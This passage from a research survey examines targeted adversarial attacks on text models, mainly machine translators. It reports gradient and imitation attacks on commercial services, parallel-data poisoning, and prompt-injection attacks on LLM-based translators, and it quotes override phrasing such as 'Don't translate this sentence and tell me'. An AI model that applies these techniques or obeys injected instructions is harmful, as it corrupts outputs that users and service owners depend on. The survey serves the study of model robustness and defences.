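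The results on AG's News give a rough lower limit for targeted transfer. Each text has three wrong labels, so SEP-Attack's non-targeted search against BERT would reach a random target on about 20% of texts by chance. With 1,000 classes, only one error in 999 would hit the target by chance. The 1.6% from ImageNet is therefore a poor guide to news classifiers with four labels, even though the reason for the gap applies to both.

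None of the papers on these three attacks reports how often a label chosen in advance transfers between text classifiers with more than two classes, and such measurements are scarce. The closest result is for T3, the attack that adds a sentence to a review. Wang and colleagues report that it transfers better than earlier attacks on sentiment classifiers and question-answering models, but this doesn't show that the chosen label usually transfers.

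Researchers do measure targeted transfer in attacks on image inputs, and success rates have risen far above those of 2016. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reached the chosen ImageNet label 67% of the time with a single substitute, CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In 2026, *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* reported an average success rate of 66.7% on five closed models that accept images, including Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. These rates depend heavily on how close the output must be to the target. When *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) required a similarity score of 0.9, its attack succeeded on only 3% to 15% of images.

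## White-box targeted attacks on machine translation

A translation model picks every word of its output from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. An attacker could demand one exact wrong sentence, but most researchers have set easier targets, which concern a single word or a few keywords. Suppose the correct translation is "The officer helps the protesters":

| Goal | Outputs that would count as a success |
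|---|---|
| Remove "helps" | "The officer sees the protesters", "The officer the protesters" |
| Replace "helps" with "arrests" | "The officer arrests the protesters" |
| Insert "arrests" anywhere | "The officer arrests the protesters", "The officer helps after the arrests" |

Inserting a keyword is a stricter goal than removing a word, but the attacker doesn't control what the rest of the sentence says about the keyword. Replacing a word is the strictest of the three goals if the other words have to stay the same.

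Changing one word in a translation can do more harm than garbling the whole sentence, because readers will distrust gibberish. In 2017, Facebook's translation system turned an Arabic "good morning" into "attack them", which led to a wrongful arrest. The error was accidental, but an attacker might want to cause one like it.

### Removing and replacing words

In *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018) attacked models that read text one character at a time and translate TED talks from French, German and Czech into English. The attack uses HotFlip's gradient estimate to rank possible edits, which can replace, insert or delete a character or swap two neighbouring ones.

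The attacker uses the same estimate for each goal and changes only the loss. Let J(x, y) be the model's loss on the correct translation y of the source text x, and let J(x, y_t) be the part of it that concerns a single word t:

| Goal | What the attacker tries to make as large as possible |
|---|---|
| Cause any error | J(x, y) |
| Remove the word t | J(x, y_t) |
| Replace t with t′ | −J(x, y_t′) |

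The minus sign in the last row means that the attacker lowers the loss on the new word. So an edit that makes the model write "doctor" instead of "therapist" removes the original word but doesn't help an attacker who wants "psychopath".

In the non-targeted test, the attacker made one edit in every word. Ebrahimi and colleagues measured the damage with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many short word sequences a translation shares with a correct one. The French model scores about 37 on normal text. Replacing characters chosen using the gradient reduced this to 4.3, and replacing random characters reduced it to 7.0. On German and Czech, swapping random pairs of neighbouring characters did slightly more damage than swapping pairs chosen using the gradient. Access to the parameters therefore helps little if an attacker only wants to break these models.

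The gradient helped much more with removing a chosen word. In successful attacks, the white-box attacker changed an average of 1.9 characters in French and German sentences and 1.5 in Czech ones, while the random attacker changed 5.3 to 7.7. The white-box attacker also sent about a quarter as many queries, but running backward passes and sorting gradients made the running times similar.

An attack also had to leave the rest of the translation mostly unchanged to count as a success. Ebrahimi and colleagues compared each output with an ideal one in which only the chosen word had changed, and plotted success rates for stricter and looser versions of this test. The white-box attacker did significantly better than the random one at both removing and replacing the chosen word.

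The replacement attack succeeded far less often than the removal attack, even though it used a stronger search, with a beam of five texts instead of one. Both attacks could change up to 20% of the characters. When the new word was the model's 100th most likely choice for that position, replacement succeeded less than a tenth as often as when it was the second most likely.

These results support the claim that targeted attacks are harder than non-targeted ones when the attacker has the same access. They are weaker evidence that targeted attacks need access to the model's parameters, because the black-box attacker chose its edits at random, without using the model's probabilities to decide which to keep. Gradient-guided edits clearly work better than random ones, but a fairer comparison would have used a score-based attacker, who could test each edit and keep those that raise the probability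 of "psychopath".

The edits can also change or destroy the meaning of the source word. Ebrahimi and colleagues rejected any edit that turned one known word into another, such as "nacht" (night) into "nackt" (naked), because "naked" would then be the right translation. But to change "competition" into "throwaway", the attack turned the German "Wettbewerb" into "erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt", which a human translator could not recognize as "competition" either.

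### Inserting keywords with Seq2Sick

Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018), in *Seq2Sick*, replaced whole words and let the keyword appear at any position. For each position t in the output, their loss compares the keyword's score with the highest score of any other word, and takes the position where the keyword is closest to winning:

loss = the minimum over t of max(−ε, highest other score at t − keyword's score at t)

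Suppose the keyword trails by 5.0 points at the first position, 1.5 at the second and 3.0 at the third. The loss is the smallest gap, 1.5, so the attacker works on the second position. Once the keyword leads there by the margin ε, increasing the lead no longer lowers the loss.

To target several keywords, the attacker adds up their losses. This may push two keywords toward the same position, where only one can appear. The attacker therefore excludes from the loss any position that already contains a keyword, so the remaining keywords must appear elsewhere.

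The search projects the changed embeddings back to real words after every step. In a test on a summarising model, Cheng and colleagues projected only at the end, and all 100 attacks failed because the nearest real words were too far from the embeddings the search had found.

The attacker also wants to leave most words unchanged. The usual penalty, the sum of squared changes, discourages this because it penalizes one large change more than several small ones. Changing one embedding by 4 units gives a penalty of 16, while changing four embeddings by 1 unit each gives a penalty of only 4. Seq2Sick instead adds up the lengths of the changes, so the penalty is 4 in both cases. This penalty, called the group lasso, shrinks small changes to exactly zero. Another penalty keeps the embeddings close to those of real words, so that projection alters them less.

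Cheng and colleagues attacked an English-to-German LSTM with attention on 500 image captions that averaged 11.5 words. They drew the keywords at random from German nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. The last column gives the BLEU score between the original and altered English, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Goal | Success | English words changed | Similarity of the English texts |
|---|---|---|---|
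| One keyword | 100.0% | 1.8 | 0.705 |
| Two keywords | 91.0% | 4.0 | 0.303 |
| Three keywords | 69.6% | 5.3 | 0.205 |
| No original word left in its place | 89.4% | 3.5 | 0.349 |

Cheng and colleagues did not run an ordinary non-targeted attack because they considered it trivial and expected 100% success. The attack that targeted one keyword also reached 100%, so success rates would not distinguish the two goals. The number of edits better shows the added difficulty of a stricter target. Targeting three keywords required changing nearly half of the words in an average caption, and the attack still failed on three captions in ten. Cheng and colleagues also report that the one-keyword attack had a 17% lower success rate against a transformer that reads fragments of words.

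To check that its edits preserved meaning, Seq2Sick ran a sentiment classifier on 500 sentences from the summarising experiment, and the edits changed the result for only 2.2% of them. This is a weak test because two sentences can have the same sentiment and be about different things. In one example, the attacker wanted "Hund" and "sitzt" ("dog" and "sits") in the German translation of a sentence about two men wearing swim trunks. Seq2Sick changed "swim trunks jump" to "dog Leon comes". A good translator would also use "Hund" when translating the edited sentence.

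### A higher success rate on newer models

In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation*, Sadrizadeh, Dabiri Aghdam and colleagues (2023) attacked Marian transformer models translating English news into French and German. Their attack also alternates gradient steps with projection, but it uses embeddings from GPT-2 instead of the translator's own to measure how much a word has changed, because they expected these to track meaning better. At every step, the attack again looks for the output position where the keyword is easiest to insert. If the attack fails, it tries again with a weaker penalty on changes.

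The experiments used 1,000 sentences in each language, averaging about 27 words. One keyword was always "war", and the others were the 2nd, 10th or 100th most likely word at some position in the translation. The similarity score uses a separate sentence encoder to compare the whole English sentence before and after the attack, and covers only successful attacks.

| Keyword | French, new attack | French, Seq2Sick | German, new attack | German, Seq2Sick | Similarity, new attack (French and German) |
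|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "War" | 99.3% | 86.7% | 83.8% | 27.4% | 0.83 and 0.77 |
| 2nd most likely | 76.1% | 69.3% | 78.6% | 68.7% | 0.91 and 0.90 |
| 10th most likely | 80.8% | 63.9% | 75.3% | 61.7% | 0.87 and 0.86 |
| 100th most likely | 85.5% | 61.9% | 80.8% | 62.6% | 0.84 and 0.83 |

The new attack inserted the keyword in more than 75% of sentences in every test. Less likely words were not harder to produce, unlike in the character-level experiment. Much of this difference is probably due to how the two experiments counted success. Sadrizadeh and colleagues accepted any translation that contained the keyword, while Ebrahimi and colleagues also required the rest of the translation to stay intact. Similarity scores fell for less likely keywords, which suggests that the attack changed the English more to produce them.

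Some of these successes may not be errors. In one example, the keyword was "programme", and the model had translated "rescue package" in the source as "plan de sauvetage". After the attack changed "bureaucracy" to "workforc" at the end of the sentence, the model switched to "programme de sauvetage", which is also a reasonable translation. The second most likely word at a position will often be a near-synonym of the first, so inserting it may do no harm.

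### When the output is wrong only for the old sentence

Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, had already pointed out that a changed translation is a fault only if the source text still means the same. They proposed adding the similarity of the original and altered source texts to the relative loss of translation quality, each measured between 0 and 1. An attack succeeds if the sum is greater than 1, that is, if it destroys more meaning in the output than in the input.

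They tested non-targeted attacks that use the gradient to replace words, and measured source similarity and loss of translation quality with chrF, a score for shared character sequences. For a word-based LSTM translating French to English, unrestricted replacements kept a source similarity of 0.74 and reduced translation quality by 0.26. These sum to 1.00, which means the attack damaged the translation only as much as the source. Limiting the replacements to words with similar embeddings gave a sum of 0.93. Only misspellings made by swapping characters did clearly more damage to the translation than to the source, with a sum of 1.10.

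For a keyword attack, Michel and colleagues recommended checking that the keyword appears in the output and that its translation does not appear in the source. Neither Cheng and colleagues nor Sadrizadeh and colleagues included this check in their success rates.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks for Neural Machine Translation*, measured how much this matters and concluded that such success rates are "largely overestimated". One of their examples works like this:

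1. The attacker wants the Chinese word 睡觉 ("sleep") in the translation of an English sentence that doesn't mention sleep.
2. The attack puts the word "sleeping" into the English sentence.
3. The model translates "sleeping" as 睡觉.
4. The success test finds 睡觉 in the output but not in the correct translation of the original sentence, so it counts a success.

睡觉 belongs in the correct translation of the altered sentence, because that sentence no longer means what the original did. The test wrongly assumes that the meaning is unchanged. Removal attacks can exploit the same assumption. An attacker who wants to remove 工作 ("work") from the output can delete "working" from the English, and the translation is still correct.

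Wu and colleagues ran several attacks on a transformer that translates English news into Chinese. They used a bilingual dictionary to find invalid successes, in which the attack had added the keyword's English equivalent to the source text or, when the goal was to remove the keyword, deleted that equivalent. The last column multiplies the reported success rate by the share of successes that were valid.

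| Goal | Attack | Reported success | Invalid share of successes | Valid success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a keyword | White-box TextFooler | 0.9% | 25.0% | 0.6% |
| Insert a keyword | Seq2Sick | 59.2% | 44.2% | 33.0% |
| Remove a word | Random replacement of 30% of the text | 53.9% | 64.1% | 19.4% |
| Remove a word | White-box TextFooler | 84.6% | 60.8% | 33.1% |
| Remove a word | Targeted Flips, a word-swapping attack | 45.6% | 67.7% | 14.7% |

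Random replacement is missing from the insertion rows because it never produced the keyword, yet the same random edits removed the chosen word from more than half of the translations. TextFooler, adapted to use gradients, shows a similar gap between insertion and removal. Both gaps are smaller but still large when the invalid successes are excluded.

The dictionary check would miss an attack that puts "detectives" into the source to get "police" in the output, as Cheng and colleagues' Seq2Sick attack did on a summarising model. The true share of invalid successes could therefore be higher than the table shows.

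Other papers reach similar conclusions about attacks that only try to degrade a translation. *TransFool* (2023) calls Seq2Sick's successful examples "not valid" because they are neither fluent nor close in meaning to the originals. *Machine Translation Models Stand Strong in the Face of Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports low success rates against Marian models trained on English and Russian, and does not count a faithful translation of a distorted sentence as a successful attack.

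### A stricter test

Wu and colleagues propose a test that starts from a word in the source sentence, such as "working". The attacker may change any word except this one. The attack succeeds only if the output contains none of the word's dictionary translations, and the altered sentence must be fluent and meaningful.

Checking every translation matters because an edit can change which sense of a word is correct. "Working" translates as 工作 when it describes someone's job but can be 作用 when it describes something taking effect. If an edit changes the context and the output switches between the two, the new translation may well be correct.

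They also designed an attack called TWGA for this test. Like the attack by Guo and colleagues on text classifiers, it searches over word probabilities. Its loss pushes the scores of all correct translations below that of the best alternative at every output step. Two language models, one reading forwards and one backwards, penalise unnatural sentences.

The table shows success rates on English news. Wu and colleagues reversed Seq2Sick's loss so that it would remove a word instead of inserting one.

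| Attack | Against an LSTM | Against a transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Random replacement | 14.9% | 10.6% |
| White-box TextFooler | 45.1% | 32.8% |
| Targeted Flips | 33.9% | 34.5% |
| Seq2Sick, reversed | 57.7% | 47.2% |
| TWGA | 82.8% | 72.9% |

Random replacement and TextFooler do much worse here than under the old removal test, where they succeeded on 53.9% and 84.6% of sentences against the transformer. TWGA still often succeeds without changing the word targeted for mistranslation. On a larger set of nearly 54,000 test cases from web pages, TWGA's success rate against the transformer fell to 57.9%, compared with 42.4% for Seq2Sick.

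These rates may overstate TWGA's success. Annotators rated its versions of 100 sentences on which every attack except random replacement could be compared, and found 34% fully meaningful, 60% mediocre and 6% meaningless. If those shares held for all of its successes on news, TWGA would produce a fully meaningful sentence with a mistranslated word in about 25% of cases.

The stricter test also covers only removal attacks, which count as successful if the chosen word is translated wrongly in any way. It does not measure whether an attacker can insert a keyword without adding its meaning to the source. Wu and colleagues left out the attack by Sadrizadeh and colleagues, so nobody knows how many of its successes would pass a dictionary check. There appears to be no published reply to Wu and colleagues' criticism, and no later attack seems to have adopted their test.

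### Attacks through images and sound

Some models produce sentences from images or sound, which an attacker can change by tiny amounts. *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) attacks Show-and-Tell, a model that writes captions for photographs. This is the captioning attack in Belinkov and Glass's table. The paper shares several authors with Seq2Sick and uses almost the same keyword loss, but its attack changes pixels instead of words.

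Chen and colleagues tried to make the captioning model give each of 1,000 photographs the exact caption it had written for another photograph. They succeeded on 95.8%, with changes too small to see. In one case, the model captioned a picture of a stop sign "A brown teddy bear laying on top of a bed". Attacks that aimed to insert one, two or three keywords into the caption succeeded on 97.1%, 97.5% and 96.0% of images, respectively.

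Requiring a whole sentence therefore barely lowered the attack's success rate, even though the number of possible captions is enormous. Three keywords were also nearly as easy to get as one, whereas Seq2Sick's success rate fell from 100% for one keyword to 69.6% for three. This suggests that much of the difficulty in attacking translation comes from the discrete input. The comparison isn't exact because the models differ, and because Chen and colleagues took their keywords from a real caption, which made them fit together better than Seq2Sick's random ones.

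In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) similarly attacked recent speech translation models. With access to the parameters, they added noise to 12 recordings in six languages to make the translation one of five sentences, such as "Are you insane?" They counted an attack as successful if the output was close enough in meaning to the target, so "Have you no shame?" could count for "Shame on you."

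The table shows results for four versions of Seamless, a speech translation model, when the target language was English. Each figure is the number of successes in 60 attempts.

| Model | Strongest noise | Medium noise | Weakest noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seamless Large | 59 | 52 | 32 |
| Seamless Medium | 60 | 57 | 44 |
| Seamless M4T v2 | 57 | 54 | 25 |
| Seamless Expressive | 55 | 49 | 36 |

The noise is less subtle than the changes to the photographs. On PESQ, a measure of speech quality that runs from about 1 to 4.5, recordings with medium noise scored 1.4 and those with the weakest noise scored 2.4. But listeners could generally still understand the speech with medium noise, so the correct translation stays the same and "Are you insane?" is a real error. Keyword attacks on text often don't cause a real error, because the attacker can get the keyword into the translation by changing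 what the source says.

Liu and colleagues also generated music that the models translate as a chosen sentence, so the attack needs no speech recording. Against Seamless Large, the music produced the English target in nine of ten cases, and in about half when they played it through a loudspeaker and re-recorded it. Attacks through sound are more fragile than edits to text, which survive copying unchanged. Compressing the noisy recordings as MP3 files reduced the successes against Seamless Large from 52 to 27.

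## Black-box targeted attacks on machine translation

A commercial translation service returns only a finished sentence, so the white-box attacks on keywords don't work on it directly. Some researchers instead send the service altered sentences until one has the effect they want, while others train a copy of the service and attack the copy.

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, sent altered sentences to Google Translate. Belinkov and Glass name this translation attack as an exception to their claim that targeted attacks typically need the model's parameters.

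### Searching near the original sentence

Swapping words at random mostly produces bad English. Zhao and colleagues instead represented a whole sentence as a list of 100 numbers, changed the numbers slightly, and turned the result back into a sentence.

This takes several neural networks. An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which compresses a sentence into a code of 300 numbers, and a decoder, which turns such a code into a sentence. Many codes don't match any sensible sentence, so a generator learns to turn lists of 100 random numbers into codes that resemble those of real sentences. An inverter learns the reverse, mapping the code of a real sentence to a point in the generator's 100-dimensional input space.

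Zhao and colleagues trained these networks on sentences of up to ten words from SNLI, which has 570,000 pairs of English sentences. The training needs no queries to the translator. The attack then works like this:

1. The encoder and inverter turn the original sentence into a point in the 100-dimensional space.
2. The attacker draws 100 random points at a distance of at most 0.01 from it.
3. The generator and decoder turn each of these points into an English sentence.
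4. The attacker sends each sentence to the translator and applies a probing function to the output.
5. If any sentence passes, the attacker keeps the one whose point is closest to the original. If none does, the attacker draws 100 new points at a distance between 0.01 and 0.02, and continues outwards.

The general method, which Zhao and colleagues also used on classifiers, is non-targeted. Let I(x) be the point for the original sentence x, and let G(z) be the sentence that the generator and decoder write from a point z. The attack looks for:

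x* = G(z*), where z* is the point closest to I(x) such that f(G(z*)) ≠ f(x)

Any change in the output satisfies this condition, so it would be useless for translation, where almost every edit changes the output. Zhao and colleagues replaced it with a probing function. The target is in the probing function rather than the search method, which may be why Zhang and colleagues list the attack as non-targeted.

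The probe returns only yes or no, so this is a hard-label attack. Zhao and colleagues don't report how many queries the translation examples took. When they attacked three classifiers on SNLI, the successful points lay at average distances of 0.12 to 0.26. At those distances, the steps above would take about 1,200 to 2,600 queries per sentence.

Their second search method is about four times faster and gives similar results. It starts with a wide range of distances and samples 100 points from it. If a sentence passes, its distance becomes the new outer limit. If none passes, the search narrows to the outer half of the range. Once the range is narrow, the method checks thin layers just inside the best distance found so far, in case a closer point also works. The published translation examples came from the slower search.

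Zhao and colleagues write that both methods are guaranteed to find an adversarial example. This can't be true for every probe, because the decoder generates sentences like those in SNLI, which mostly describe everyday scenes. It may never generate one whose translation contains "Zinssatz" ("interest rate").

Nearby points don't always give sentences with similar meanings either. Small changes to the point for "A man playing an electric guitar on stage" produced "A man is playing an acoustic guitar" but also "A man is playing with an elephant".

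### What the two probes found

Zhao and colleagues attacked Google Translate's English-to-German system as of 15 October 2017. They used two probes: one passes if the translation contains "stehen" ("stand"), and the other passes if the English sentence has two verbs but the German has only one. The table shows some of their examples, with the German output translated back into English.

| Probe | Original sentence | Altered sentence | Meaning of the German output |
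|---|---|---|---|
| Insert "stehen" | A man and woman sitting on the sidewalk. | A man and woman stand on the bench. | A man and a woman stand on the bench. |
| Insert "stehen" | People sitting on the floor. | People standing on the field. | People who are standing on the field. |
| Drop a verb | People sitting in a dim restaurant eating. | People sitting in a living room eating. | People sitting in a living room. |
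| Drop a verb | Elderly people walking down a city street. | A man walking down a street playing. | A man playing along a street. |
| Drop a verb | A man looks back while laughing and walking. | A man is laughing walking down the ground. | A man laughs on the floor. |

In all three published examples for "stehen", the altered English contains "stand" or "standing", so the German is correct. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that these examples don't expose weaknesses in the translator, and suggest using them to help people learn a language. The attack put a chosen word into the output without access to the parameters, but a person could do the same by looking up the word in a dictionary and adding its English translation to the input. Counting such cases as successes is a mistake, and it is why Wu and colleagues call the results of white-box attacks overestimated.

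The dropped-verb probe finds errors. In the restaurant example, Google Translate fused "essen" ("eat") with the word for living room, producing "Wohnzimmeressen", a noun that reads like "living-room meal". The altered sentence no longer means the same as the original, but this matters less here because the probe compares the German translation with the altered sentence. The stricter test that Wu and colleagues later proposed works similarly.

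Like other removal attacks, this one aims only to remove a word from the translation, which is a weaker goal than making a chosen wrong word appear. Some of the altered sentences, such as the one about walking down the ground, are also so strange that a mistranslation is excusable.

The paper gives no success rate for either probe. Zhao and colleagues conclude that Google Translate "often" dropped such verbs, but they published only four examples. They also didn't ask people to rate the sentences from the translation attack. In a small study of their attack on SNLI classifiers, people judged 81% of the altered sentences similar to the original when the attack targeted an LSTM, but only 58% when it targeted a more accurate classifier.

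### Imitating a commercial translator

Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, instead attacked substitute models, which they call imitation models. To build them, they sent about 4.5 million English sentences from a public collection to Google Translate, Bing and Systran, then trained a transformer on each service's German translations.

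They estimated that these translations would cost about $12,800 at Google's official prices and $6,000 at Bing's. Collecting them from a free demonstration page with rented computers would cost about $10. These estimates leave out the cost of training.

The table compares each service with its imitation. The last column is the BLEU score between the two systems' translations of the same news sentences, which measures how much their wording overlaps.

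| Service | BLEU on news, service and imitation | BLEU on TED talks, service and imitation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 32.0 and 31.5 | 32.0 and 31.1 | 65.6 |
| Bing | 32.9 and 32.4 | 32.7 and 32.0 | 67.7 |
| Systran | 27.8 and 27.6 | 32.0 and 31.4 | 69.0 |

Agreement matters more than quality for transfer, because two equally good translators can make different mistakes. As a rough reference, the team trained two transformers on the same German-to-English data from different random starting points, and their agreement was 62.1.

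The attacker doesn't need to know how the service works. Wallace and colleagues tested this by training an imitation of their own translation system, using a different architecture and text from a different field. The imitation scored 33.8 BLEU, compared with 34.6 for the original, and their agreement was 63.2. The method also worked for Nepali to English, where Google's system scored 22.1 and its imitation 22.0.

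### Attacks that transferred to the services

The attackers had the parameters of each imitation, so they could use the same gradient estimate as HotFlip. At each step they tested the 50 most promising replacements for every position in the English text and kept the best one. They used this search for four attacks:

- **Targeted flips** replace one chosen word in the translation with another. The "22°C" that appeared in a cry for help about the heat was a targeted flip against Google Translate. In another, Systran wrote "froh" ("happy") instead of "grau" ("grey") in a sentence about Hong Kong and China.
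- **Malicious nonsense** starts with a sentence such as "I will kill you" and garbles the English for as long as the translation stays the same. Google Translate turned a string ending in "tobobombier the Laaand" into the German for "I will bomb the country".
- **An untargeted trigger** is a phrase that ruins the translation of any text it follows.
- **A suffix dropper** is a phrase that makes the translator leave out both the phrase and everything after it.

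For the flips, Wallace and colleagues used 200 news sentences. For each one, they picked a random German word in the translation that had an antonym, and tried to make the model output the antonym instead. The attack was not allowed to add the antonym's English translation, or synonyms of it, to the source. This rules out the method behind the "stehen" examples, but the attack can still change the English word whose translation it is meant to flip, which is the problem Wu and colleagues found with removal attacks.

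The next table gives the results for the two attacks that the team tried on all three services. The transfer rate covers only the attacks that worked on the imitation, so the last column is the imitation success rate times the transfer rate, which gives the share of all sentences where the attack worked on both the imitation and the service.

| Attack | Service | Success on the imitation | Transfer to the service | Success on the service, all sentences |
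|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted flip | Google | 87.5% | 22.0% | 19% |
| Targeted flip | Bing | 79.5% | 12.0% | 10% |
| Targeted flip | Systran | 77.0% | 23.0% | 18% |
| Malicious nonsense | Google | 88.0% | 17.5% | 15% |
| Malicious nonsense | Bing | 90.5% | 14.5% | 13% |
| Malicious nonsense | Systran | 91.0% | 11.0% | 10% |

The flips changed 10% to 13% of the English tokens. They are the clearest evidence that an attacker can push a commercial translator towards a chosen wrong word without access to its parameters, although most attempts failed.

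The transfer rates are well above the 1.6% that Liu and colleagues found for chosen labels on images, partly because the substitute models were trained to copy the translation services. Attacks on a transformer trained on ordinary public translations transferred to Google only 8.8% of the time, about half as often as attacks on the imitation model. Antonyms may also be easy targets because they appear in similar sentences, so a translation model may give either one a high probability.

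Malicious nonsense is targeted in the sense that the attacker chooses the output in advance. But the attacker starts from a sentence that already has that translation, which is much easier than changing a harmless sentence's translation into a threat. It is also debatable whether the output is wrong, since garbled text has no agreed translation and a human might guess the same meaning.

The team tested the other two attacks on one service each. When they added the German word "Siehe" ("see") seven times to English sentences, Systran's translations had a BLEU score of only 5.5 against its translations of the original sentences. Adding seven random tokens instead gave a score of about 60. The suffix dropper worked on 76 of 100 texts sent to Bing. Each text joined an ordinary statement, the dropper phrase and a message such as "the secret code is HX532". When the attack worked, the German translation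 contained only the statement. The attacker controls which part of the text disappears but doesn't choose any words of the output.

These results don't show how much harder the targeted attacks were. A BLEU score for the untargeted trigger can't be compared with a success rate for flips, and there is no test of ordinary errors on the same 200 sentences.

### A defence against imitation

Wallace and colleagues also proposed a way to make a translator harder to imitate. For each request, the translator produces 100 alternative translations and discards those that differ too much from its normal output. It then calculates how each remaining translation would affect an imitation's training, and returns the one that would push the training furthest off course. The translator's owner doesn't have the attacker's model, so the calculation uses ten saved versions of a similar transformer.

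The team tested the defence on their own German-to-English translator, using malicious nonsense attacks. Without the defence, 38% of attacks transferred from the imitation model. With it, the rate fell to 32.5%, 29.5% or 27%, depending on how far the returned translation could differ from the normal one. Some attacks would transfer even without imitation, since the rate between two transformers trained on separate halves of the data was 11.5%. The defence therefore removed between a fifth and two-fifths of the extra risk that imitation created.

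The defence makes translations worse for honest users. At one setting, the translator's own BLEU score fell from 34.6 to 33.8, while the imitation's fell from 34.5 to 32.7. The owner also has to generate 100 translations and run a backward pass for each. The team didn't test whether the defence reduces the transfer of targeted flips.

### Later attacks

In *A Targeted Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation with Parallel Data Poisoning*, Xu, Guzmán and colleagues (2020) planted false translations in web pages that a company might collect as training data, so that the finished translator would produce a particular mistranslation. This attack is targeted and doesn't require access to the model's parameters, but it changes the model rather than the input, so it isn't an adversarial example.

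Most later black-box attacks on inputs only try to make translations worse. *TransFool* creates its examples on a Marian model and tests them on the larger mBART50 with a few queries. These examples damaged mBART50's translations more than the white-box version of the attack did. *A Relaxed Optimization Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation Models* (2023) uses the same two models, and its attack worked almost as well without access to the target model's parameters. It took about 19 seconds per sentence for English to French, while an earlier black-box word-replacement attack took about 1,905. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* extends its substitute-model attack from classifiers to translation and measures the resulting loss of translation quality.

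*Translate your gibberish* (Chertkov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2023) used a gradient-free search to attack the Google, DeepL and Yandex translation services directly, between Russian and English. Nonsense inputs produced wrong or offensive translations, and the services refused to translate some harmless-looking phrases. The search aimed to find failures rather than to obtain a translation chosen in advance.

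The newest of these attacks, from *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues, 2026), trains Llama 3.1 to rewrite English sentences so that they translate badly into Italian. During training, Llama writes several versions of each sentence, two open translators translate them, and another model estimates the quality of the translations. Versions that lead to worse translations earn a higher reward, as long as they stay grammatical and roughly keep the original meaning and length. After training, Llama rewrites new sentences without querying the translator.

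On news and other texts from 2025, the rewrites lowered the average estimated quality from 0.63 to 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. Asking the same language model for difficult rewrites without the training had no such effect. Ten native German speakers also rated translations into German, a language not used in the training. Their average score fell from 56.5 out of 100 for the original sentences to 41.3 for the rewrites. They judged each translation against the rewritten English, so the lower scores reflect translation errors rather than changes to the English sentences.

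Turning this into a targeted attack would take more than a new reward. The training method compares versions of a sentence and favours the better ones. A small loss of quality is enough to rank one version above another, but a test for a rare keyword would usually fail on all of them, leaving the model nothing to learn from.

### Translators built on language models

Many machine translation systems are now general language models prompted to translate a text. An attacker can put a competing instruction in that text, which is called prompt injection. Miceli-Barone and Sun (2024), in *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*, tested this on the systems in a 2024 translation competition. They tried to make each system answer a question instead of translating it. The simplest attack put "Don't translate this sentence and tell me" before the question. A "task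 switch" attack instead supplied a finished translation, followed by an instruction to answer the question.

The table shows the share of outputs that GPT-4o mini judged to be answers, averaged over language pairs.

| Type of translator | No attack | Direct instruction | Task switch | Task switch with a worked example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General language models | 6% | 46% | 39% | 36% |
| Language models tuned for translation | 6% | 26% | 31% | 27% |
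| Other competition systems | 6% | 22% | 30% | 23% |
| Commercial online services | 7% | 14% | 32% | 28% |

The judge probably made some mistakes, since the rate was 6% to 7% even without an attack. Miceli-Barone and Sun found the commercial services the most robust overall, but a task switch worked on them about as often as on the competition systems. The attack is targeted at a behaviour, since the attacker chooses the question and counts any answer as a success.

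According to The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words*, Google moved its translation service to Gemini language models in late 2025. The move replaced the Google systems that Zhao and colleagues attacked in 2017 and Wallace and colleagues attacked in 2020. Bing's and Systran's systems have probably changed too. The transfer rates from 2020 are therefore not estimates of how often attacks would transfer to today's services.

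The change also made Google Translate vulnerable to prompt injection. In February 2026, users found that it would answer a question typed in Chinese if they added a line in English asking for the answer in parentheses. *Prompt injection in Google Translate reveals base model*, a LessWrong post, reports the outputs "(Paris)" for the capital of France and "(4)" for two plus two. The attacker knows these outputs in advance, so the attack is targeted even in the strict sense. It needs neither a substitute model nor thousands of queries, and the output is clearly wrong as a translation, unlike the sentences with "stehen". But the attacker has to write the whole text, including an instruction that any reader would notice, rather than make a small change to someone else's sentence.

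Nobody has published a success rate for this attack on a large set of questions. In the post, the attack got an answer to one question about half the time, and several commenters could not reproduce the behaviour, especially on phones. Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (2026) traces the behaviour to the service's Advanced mode and reports that switching to the older Classic mode avoids it.

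## Black-box attacks on malware detectors

Belinkov and Glass claim that targeted attacks typically need the model's parameters, and attacks on malware detectors are the other exception they name. A malware detector reads a program or document and labels it malicious or benign. The attacker wants a malicious file to pass as benign, and usually doesn't know the parameters because the detector's maker keeps them private.

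### Programs as discrete inputs

Each byte of a program is a number from 0 to 255, like the brightness of a pixel. But as Park and Yener (2020) explain in *A survey on practical adversarial examples for malware classifiers*, changing a byte arbitrarily can stop the program from working. Someone attacking a malware detector therefore has to preserve what the program does, just as someone attacking a text model has to preserve the text's meaning.

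Attackers of malware detectors and of text models may both have to turn numbers back into a real input. Many detectors first reduce a file to features, a list of numbers that records, for example, which system functions the program uses. An attacker can search for a list that the detector labels benign, but there may be no working program with those features. Park and Yener found that many published attacks produce only the list, never a file. An attack on text would have the same flaw if it ended with embeddings that match no real words.

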